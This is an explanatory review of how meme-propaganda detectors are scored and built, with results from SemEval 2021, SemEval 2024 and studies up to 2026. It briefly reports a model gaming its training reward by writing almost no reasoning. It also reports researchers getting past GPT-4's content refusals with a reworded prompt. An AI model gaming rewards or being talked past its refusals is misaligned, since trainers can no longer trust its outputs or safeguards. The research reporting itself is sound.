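Hierarchical scores also tend to be higher than ordinary ones for the same answers, so a score of 0.6 in 2024 represents a weaker result than 0.6 in 2021. "Visit Russia before Russia visits you" has three gold labels, or eight counting their ancestors. A program that found only Black-and-White Fallacy would have an ordinary F1 of 0.5 but a hierarchical F1 of 0.667, because it would also get credit for that label's three ancestors. Always answering "Smears" gives an ordinary micro F1 of 0.213 over all 10,000 English texts, while the same baseline has a hierarchical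 F1 of 0.369 on the test set.

The standard way to score a whole test set is to add up the shared labels and the set sizes over all memes before dividing. The documentation of HiClass, a software library for hierarchical classification, gives the formulas in this form. As with micro F1, the most common labels have the most influence on the score, and each broad category is more common than any technique below it.

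Checking precision and recall separately can reveal a faulty system. In Bulgarian, one team's text system had a recall of 1.000 and a precision of 0.134, which suggests that it returned nearly every label for every meme. Its F1 was 0.236, below the baseline's 0.284.

Dimitrov and colleagues write that all systems beat the baseline in the English subtasks, but their tables contradict this. On text, two systems scored 0.347 and 0.199 against a baseline of 0.369. On whole memes, one system scored 0.366 against 0.447. The text baseline for the three surprise languages is also not a true majority baseline. The organisers chose Smears because it is the most frequent label across all languages combined, but Loaded Language is almost four times as common in Bulgarian texts.

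### The yes/no baseline is the wrong way round

Dimitrov and colleagues state that the baseline for subtask 2b, the yes/no question, always answers "propagandistic", the more frequent label. But the scores they report are those of a baseline that always answers "non propagandistic".

Of the 100 Macedonian test memes, 90 are labelled "propagandistic" and ten "non propagandistic". A program that always answers "non propagandistic" is right on ten. Its F1 is 2 × 10 ÷ (100 + 10) = 0.182 for that label and zero for the other, so its macro F1, the average of the two, is 0.091, which matches the reported baseline. A program that always answers "propagandistic" has an F1 of 2 × 90 ÷ (100 + 90) = 0.947 for that label and a macro F1 of 0.474.

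The other languages show the same reversal. The table also gives accuracy, the share of memes classified correctly. Accuracy equals micro F1 when every meme has exactly one label.

| Language | Reported baseline, macro F1 | True majority baseline, macro F1 | True majority baseline, accuracy | Systems below it on macro F1 | Systems above it on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.250 | 0.400 | 0.667 | 0 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
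| Bulgarian | 0.167 | 0.444 | 0.800 | 3 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Macedonian | 0.091 | 0.474 | 0.900 | 6 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Arabic | 0.227 | 0.414 | 0.706 | 1 of 14 | 0 of 14 |

The error doesn't change the ranking of the teams, but it makes the results in the surprise languages look much better than they are. Every system beat the published baseline, but six of the 14 Macedonian systems did worse than the correct one, a program that answers yes to everything. In Arabic, no system beat that program on accuracy, and the best reached 0.694.

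Macro F1 is still the fairer measure here, because a program that labels every meme as using a technique can be accurate but is useless for telling memes apart. Of the top two systems for Macedonian, MemeSifters had an accuracy of 0.90 and a macro F1 of 0.660, while BERTastic had 0.84 and 0.686. With 90 memes that use a technique and ten that don't, only one set of answers fits each pair of scores. MemeSifters recognised three of the ten memes without a technique and wrongly cleared three that used one. BERTastic recognised seven of the ten and wrongly cleared 13. MemeSifters made fewer mistakes overall, so its accuracy is higher, but BERTastic has the higher macro F1 because it was much better at recognising the rarer kind.

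Ten memes are too few to settle the question, though. If BERTastic had recognised six instead of seven, its macro F1 would have dropped to 0.657 and MemeSifters would have won.

### Before trusting a score

- Check the year, the subtask and the measure. Scores under different measures are not comparable, even for the same system.
- Calculate what a constant answer would score on the same memes. This takes only the label counts, and the published baseline may be wrong.
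- For hierarchical F1, ask how often the program named a technique and how often only a category.
- Count the test memes that have the rarest label. If there are only a handful, small differences in macro F1 mean little.
- Prefer test scores to development scores, since teams could tune their systems on the development set for months. In English text alone, 38 teams made 1,159 submissions on it. The final system of Peskine and colleagues scored 0.675 there and 0.655 on the test set.
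- Look for corrections, especially in Arabic. Laken reports that the Arabic gold labels originally had a problem and that the published scores use the corrected version. A low rank can also come from a technical slip: Peskine and colleagues scored 0.177 in Arabic because of translation errors, and 0.439 after fixing them.

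## Building a detector, and how well detectors do

Anyone building a detector must decide whether to use the picture as well as the text, where to find examples of rare techniques, and how to handle languages without training data. Dozens of teams faced these choices in the 2021 and 2024 competitions. Their systems are now dated because the underlying models have improved so much, but the comparisons between designs are still useful.

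### Combining text and image

A detector usually has one network for the text and another for the image. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, called features. Designers can combine, or fuse, the two at different points:

- **Early fusion** feeds the image features into the language model alongside the words, so that its later layers can relate them to each other.
- **Middle fusion** runs both networks almost to the end, joins their features and trains another network on the result.
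- **Late fusion** lets each network make its own predictions and then averages them.

In late fusion, each network processes its input separately, so the method is poorly suited to techniques that depend on the combination of image and text, such as the use of Smears in the meme about Ilhan Omar.

In the ACL paper, Dimitrov and colleagues compared these designs on the 2021 memes. They also tested two joint models, ViLBERT and VisualBERT, already trained on large collections of captioned images. Each score is the average of three runs.

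| Model (2021) | Input | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | Image | 0.299 | 0.080 |
| fastText | Text | 0.336 | 0.053 |
| BERT | Text | 0.377 | 0.156 |
| BERT + ResNet-152, late fusion | Both | 0.307 | 0.011 |
| BERT + ResNet-152, middle fusion | Both | 0.381 | 0.106 |
| MMBT, early fusion | Both | 0.442 | 0.083 |
| ViLBERT, joint model | Both | 0.468 | 0.090 |
| VisualBERT, joint model | Both | 0.483 | 0.119 |

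Late fusion did worse than BERT alone, and middle fusion barely improved on BERT. The early-fusion and joint models scored much higher on micro F1, and Dimitrov and colleagues concluded that detecting the techniques requires both text and image.

BERT had the best macro F1 without seeing the picture, which complicates this conclusion. The joint models' advantage must therefore have come from common techniques such as Smears, while BERT did better on average across techniques. The weakest models may have learned very little. If always answering "Smears" scores 0.354 here, as it does in the competition paper, then ResNet-152, fastText and late fusion all did worse.

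### The winners of 2021

In the SemEval-2021 paper, Dimitrov and colleagues describe more elaborate systems that competitors built using the same memes. The team MinD won the text subtask with a micro F1 of 0.593. It trained five language models, first on the PTC news articles and then on the memes, and averaged their probabilities for each technique. It also added hand-written rules, such as labelling a text as Repetition if any pair of words appeared more than three times.

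Volta won the subtask on spans with an F1 of 0.482. Its system predicted techniques for each token (a word or piece of a word) and gave each word all the techniques predicted for its pieces. TeamFPAI, in third place, treated the task as answering questions about a text. It had the highest precision, 0.652, but found few of the spans, with a recall of 0.286.

Alpha came first on whole memes with 0.581. It used image features covering the whole picture in a grid and others describing prominent objects. The final system combined three models that processed these features together with the text. MinD came second with 0.566, using late fusion. It also used a face recognition system and the positions of the text boxes, which could help with memes that depend on who is in the picture and who is speaking. The gap between the two teams is small for a test set of 200 memes, so it is only weak evidence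 that joint processing works better than late fusion.

### A winner that ignored the picture

In 2024, HierarchyEverywhere did best on whole English memes without using the images. It scored a hierarchical F1 of 0.746, ahead of NLPNCHU with 0.707 and BCAmirs with 0.705. Dimitrov and colleagues describe the winning system as a text classifier adapted to the hierarchy of techniques and trained with additional datasets.

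This could work partly because the text alone accounts for about 72% of the labels on the English memes. A program trained on the whole-meme labels can also learn to guess some of the rest. Smears are so common that guessing that label will often be correct, even without knowing who is in the picture.

Hierarchical scoring also raised scores. Suppose a meme contains Name Calling in its text and a smear that depends on the picture. A program that finds only Name Calling has an ordinary F1 of 0.667. Its hierarchical F1 is 0.857, because both techniques belong to the broader categories Ad Hominem and Ethos, and the program gets credit for those categories.

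The additional data may have contributed, but HierarchyEverywhere came only 12th in the English text subtask, with 0.643. If the team used much the same system there, extra data alone can't explain the win. On whole memes, HierarchyEverywhere had higher precision than BCAmirs, which used descriptions of the pictures (0.867 compared with 0.784). Recall was almost the same, at 0.655 for HierarchyEverywhere and 0.641 for BCAmirs, so the descriptions had not helped BCAmirs find a larger share of the labels.

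### Turning the picture into words

In *BCAmirs at SemEval-2024 Task 4*, Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2024) used the image differently. They gave each meme to GPT-4 and asked for a caption of up to 200 words, including what the person posting it was trying to convey. When GPT-4 refused because of the content, they tried a second prompt, which explained that the captions would help to detect such memes. If that also failed, which happened with fewer than ten memes in 1,000, they used a smaller captioning model. They then trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on the memes' text and the captions.

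They tested several combinations on the English development set:

| Input (2024) | Hierarchical F1 |
|---|---|
| Text | 0.667 |
| Text and image features | 0.652 |
| Text and GPT-4 caption | 0.699 |
| Text, image features and GPT-4 caption | 0.711 |

The image features came from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their descriptions. Adding them to the text alone slightly lowered the score, while adding the caption raised it. Abaskohi and colleagues suggest that models such as CLIP recognise what a picture shows but miss its metaphorical meaning. Text, captions and image features together scored best, but the team ran out of time to use that version on the test set. The team's official results come from the version with text and captions, although the competition paper describes the version with image features.

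The captions also contain GPT-4's interpretation of the words and its knowledge of politics, so the experiment does not show how much the picture itself helps. A caption that identifies a politician and explains an accusation would help even if the same information could be worked out from the text.

A later study separated description from explanation. Meguellati, Zeghina and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Semantic Augmentation for Harmful Content Detection*, used the 2024 English memes and a language model called BART. Image-captioning programs first described the pictures, and larger language models then corrected the captions and wrote explanations of the possible persuasive cues. With GPT-4o writing the explanations, the scores were:

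| Input (2025) | Hierarchical F1 on the test set |
|---|---|
| Text | 0.558 |
| Text and uncorrected caption | 0.571 |
| Text and explanation | 0.587 |
| Text, corrected caption and explanation | 0.602 |
| Explanation only | 0.561 |

The scores with explanations are averages over five sets of explanations. The study's headline result, 0.622, is apparently the best of the five. Descriptions and explanations both helped, but most of the benefit was lost when explanations replaced the original wording. Processing 9,500 memes cost $30 with GPT-4o and $3 with either Llama 3.1 70B or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas crowdworkers' captions and explanations for 2,000 memes cost about $1,100.

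These numbers show how much adding explanations helped one simple system, which the researchers deliberately did not tune. Ten of the systems that labelled whole English memes in 2024 scored above 0.622.

### Scarce data and rare techniques

914isthebest won on English text in 2024 with a score of 0.752, and BCAmirs came second with 0.699. The winning team first trained its models further on text similar to the competition's. It then used GPT-3.5 to create more training examples through step-by-step reasoning, and averaged the probabilities from five models. Dimitrov and colleagues do not say how much each step contributed.

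Peskine and colleagues tested some of these remedies separately, also on the 2024 English text. Adding the 2021 memes to the training data helped slightly. Adding 427 sentences from the PTC news corpus lowered one model's score from 0.640 to 0.633, perhaps because news articles differ so much in style from memes. MinD had used the same corpus in 2021, but it had only 687 training memes, and it trained on the news first so that the final adjustments to the model came from the memes.

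Peskine and colleagues also tried to create examples of the five rarest techniques. Translating texts into French and back did not help. They then gave GPT-4-Turbo the definition and ten real examples of each technique and asked it to write 30 or 50 new sentences. This improved overall results very slightly, but did not improve results for those five techniques.

The best single model the team listed scored 0.640 on the development set. Letting the three best models for each technique vote raised the score to 0.675, though part of that gain probably came from choosing the models on the same memes used to compute the score.

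Even this combined system was very uneven:

| Technique (English text, 2024) | Score on the development set |
|---|---|
| Appeal to Authority | 0.891 |
| Loaded Language | 0.682 |
| Smears | 0.583 |
| Bandwagon | 0.583 |
| Thought-Terminating Cliché | 0.330 |
| Straw Man | 0.286 |
| Red Herring | 0.182 |
| Obfuscation | 0.000 |

More examples do not guarantee a better score. Smears are about 20 times as common as Bandwagon in the English texts, yet the system did equally well on both. Bandwagon may be easier to learn because it often has recognisable wording, such as "everyone" or a percentage of supporters. A program can recognise a straw man only by comparing it with what the opponent really said, which a meme seldom includes.

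Another way to deal with scarce data is prompting, which means giving a language model instructions instead of training it. This worked badly with the small models of the time. When Abaskohi and colleagues prompted Vicuna-1.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, it scored 0.154 without examples and 0.407 with five. Both scores are below the 0.447 that always answering "Smears" gets on the English test memes. After training on the competition data, the same model reached 0.627.

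Larger models came closer to the trained systems. Meguellati and colleagues found that GPT-4o, given no examples, scored 0.542, slightly below their trained text model. On the simpler question of whether a meme uses any technique, Abaskohi and colleagues found that GPT-4 had a macro F1 of 0.732, compared with 0.784 for their trained system.

### Other languages

The 2024 task provided no training memes in Bulgarian, Macedonian or Arabic, so at least a third of the teams translated the test memes into English. OtterlyObsessedWithSemantics, which led the text subtask in all three languages, translated them with GPT-4 and then passed the text to a classifier built on a large language model.

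| Hierarchical F1 (2024) | English | Bulgarian | Macedonian | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Text** | | | | |
| OtterlyObsessedWithSemantics | 0.697 | 0.568 | 0.512 | 0.476 |
| 914isthebest | 0.752 | 0.463 | 0.369 | 0.360 |
| Always "Smears" | 0.369 | 0.284 | 0.307 | 0.359 |
| **Whole meme** | | | | |
| BCAmirs | 0.705 | 0.627 | 0.637 | 0.526 |
| HierarchyEverywhere | 0.746 | 0.464 | 0.357 | 0.437 |
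| Always "Smears" | 0.447 | 0.500 | 0.555 | 0.486 |

Both English winners did badly in the other three languages. In Arabic, 914isthebest scored only 0.001 more than a program that labels every meme "Smears". HierarchyEverywhere, which did not use the picture, scored below that program in all three.

Differences in the labels may explain the results on whole memes. Text labels amount to 72% of the whole-meme total in English, but only 59% in Bulgarian and 52% in Macedonian. In Bulgarian, for example, the annotators found Smears in 41 texts and in 320 whole memes. A program that uses only the text therefore misses much more in these languages than in English. HierarchyEverywhere did worst in Macedonian, where the text contributes least.

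With captions, BCAmirs came first on the whole-meme subtask in all three languages. It came only 13th on Bulgarian text, where the organisers did not provide the pictures, so the team could not generate captions. This difference is the best evidence from the competition that the picture matters, although the captions may also have made up for poor translations.

BERTastic, which won the yes/no subtask in Macedonian, used models trained on many languages instead of translation. It combined features from the image, the text and a generated description.

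The 2024 results can't show how much translation contributed to the lower scores, because the memes and the annotators also changed with the language. *UkrMeme* (October 2026) isolated the effect of translation by using GPT-5 to translate the 2021 test memes into Ukrainian while keeping the pictures and labels. The study discarded poor translations, leaving 158 of the 200 memes, and prompted four models with the English and Ukrainian versions. The scores of GPT-4.1-mini and Gemma 3 4B changed by less than 0.03. Two Qwen3-VL models lost between 0.025 and 0.095, depending on the model and the input. Good translation therefore need not lower scores much, at least with some models, and differences in content and labelling probably explain much of the 2024 drop.

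### Models in 2026

The same researchers also collected and labelled 200 original Ukrainian memes about the war. They gave the models a list of the techniques but no training or examples. The scores below are hierarchical F1, calculated as in the 2024 competition.

| Model (2026) | Translated memes, text | Translated memes, text and image | Ukrainian memes, text | Ukrainian memes, text and image |
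|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.440 | 0.537 | 0.305 | 0.323 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.416 | 0.523 | 0.326 | 0.342 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.498 | 0.569 | 0.288 | 0.334 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.556 | 0.613 | 0.343 | 0.384 |

Adding the picture helped every model on both sets, but on the Ukrainian memes it also led to more wrong labels. For Qwen3-VL-8B, recall rose from 0.310 to 0.442 while precision fell from 0.343 to 0.279. The smaller Qwen model often assigned Loaded Language, Slogans or Exaggeration to memes that had no technique, which is a serious weakness in a tool that should not flag ordinary memes.

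All the models did much worse on the original Ukrainian memes than on the translated ones. The researchers point to the local knowledge needed to understand the Ukrainian memes and the larger share of them that use no persuasion technique. The 2021 memes and their labels have also been public for years, so the models may have been trained on them. The Ukrainian labels are uncertain too, with an alpha of 0.41 between the two annotators.

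These results apply to four small models, and the study does not show how well the much stronger models available by October 2026 would do.

Alam's own group had meanwhile turned to Arabic with ArMeme (2024), a dataset of 5,725 items collected from social media. Its labels are "propaganda", "not propaganda", "not a meme" and "other", rather than the 22 techniques. In *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*, Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), including Alam, used ArMeme to train Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

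The researchers began with ordinary training on correct labels and explanations, which gave a macro F1 of 0.43. They then added technique labels for each meme, which GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout had each chosen from a list of 23 and Gemini 3 Pro had merged. This raised the score to 0.51, so the labels helped the model with the broader task of deciding whether a meme is propaganda. Adding reasoning written by GPT-4.1 raised the score to 0.54.

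The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different answers and learns from rewards. For each meme, the model produced 16 answers. A formula rewarded the correct label, the right format and an explanation similar to the reference. Training then made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The formula also had to reward reasoning of a minimum length, because otherwise the model learned to write almost no reasoning and still got most of the reward. This stage brought macro F1 to 0.597.

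Finally, the researchers trained the model on 2,000 unlabelled memes for which its answers had varied, rewarding the answer that most of its attempts gave. Macro F1 rose to 0.612, compared with 0.536 for the best earlier system that also wrote explanations. This step slightly lowered the score on a separate dataset of hateful English memes, so agreement among a model's answers is not always a reliable substitute for labels.

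Kmainasi and colleagues report results from a single training run, so small differences between the stages could be due to chance. Simpler classifiers that give no explanation had higher accuracy on ArMeme, but the new model performed more evenly across the four labels and gave a written reason that a moderator could check.
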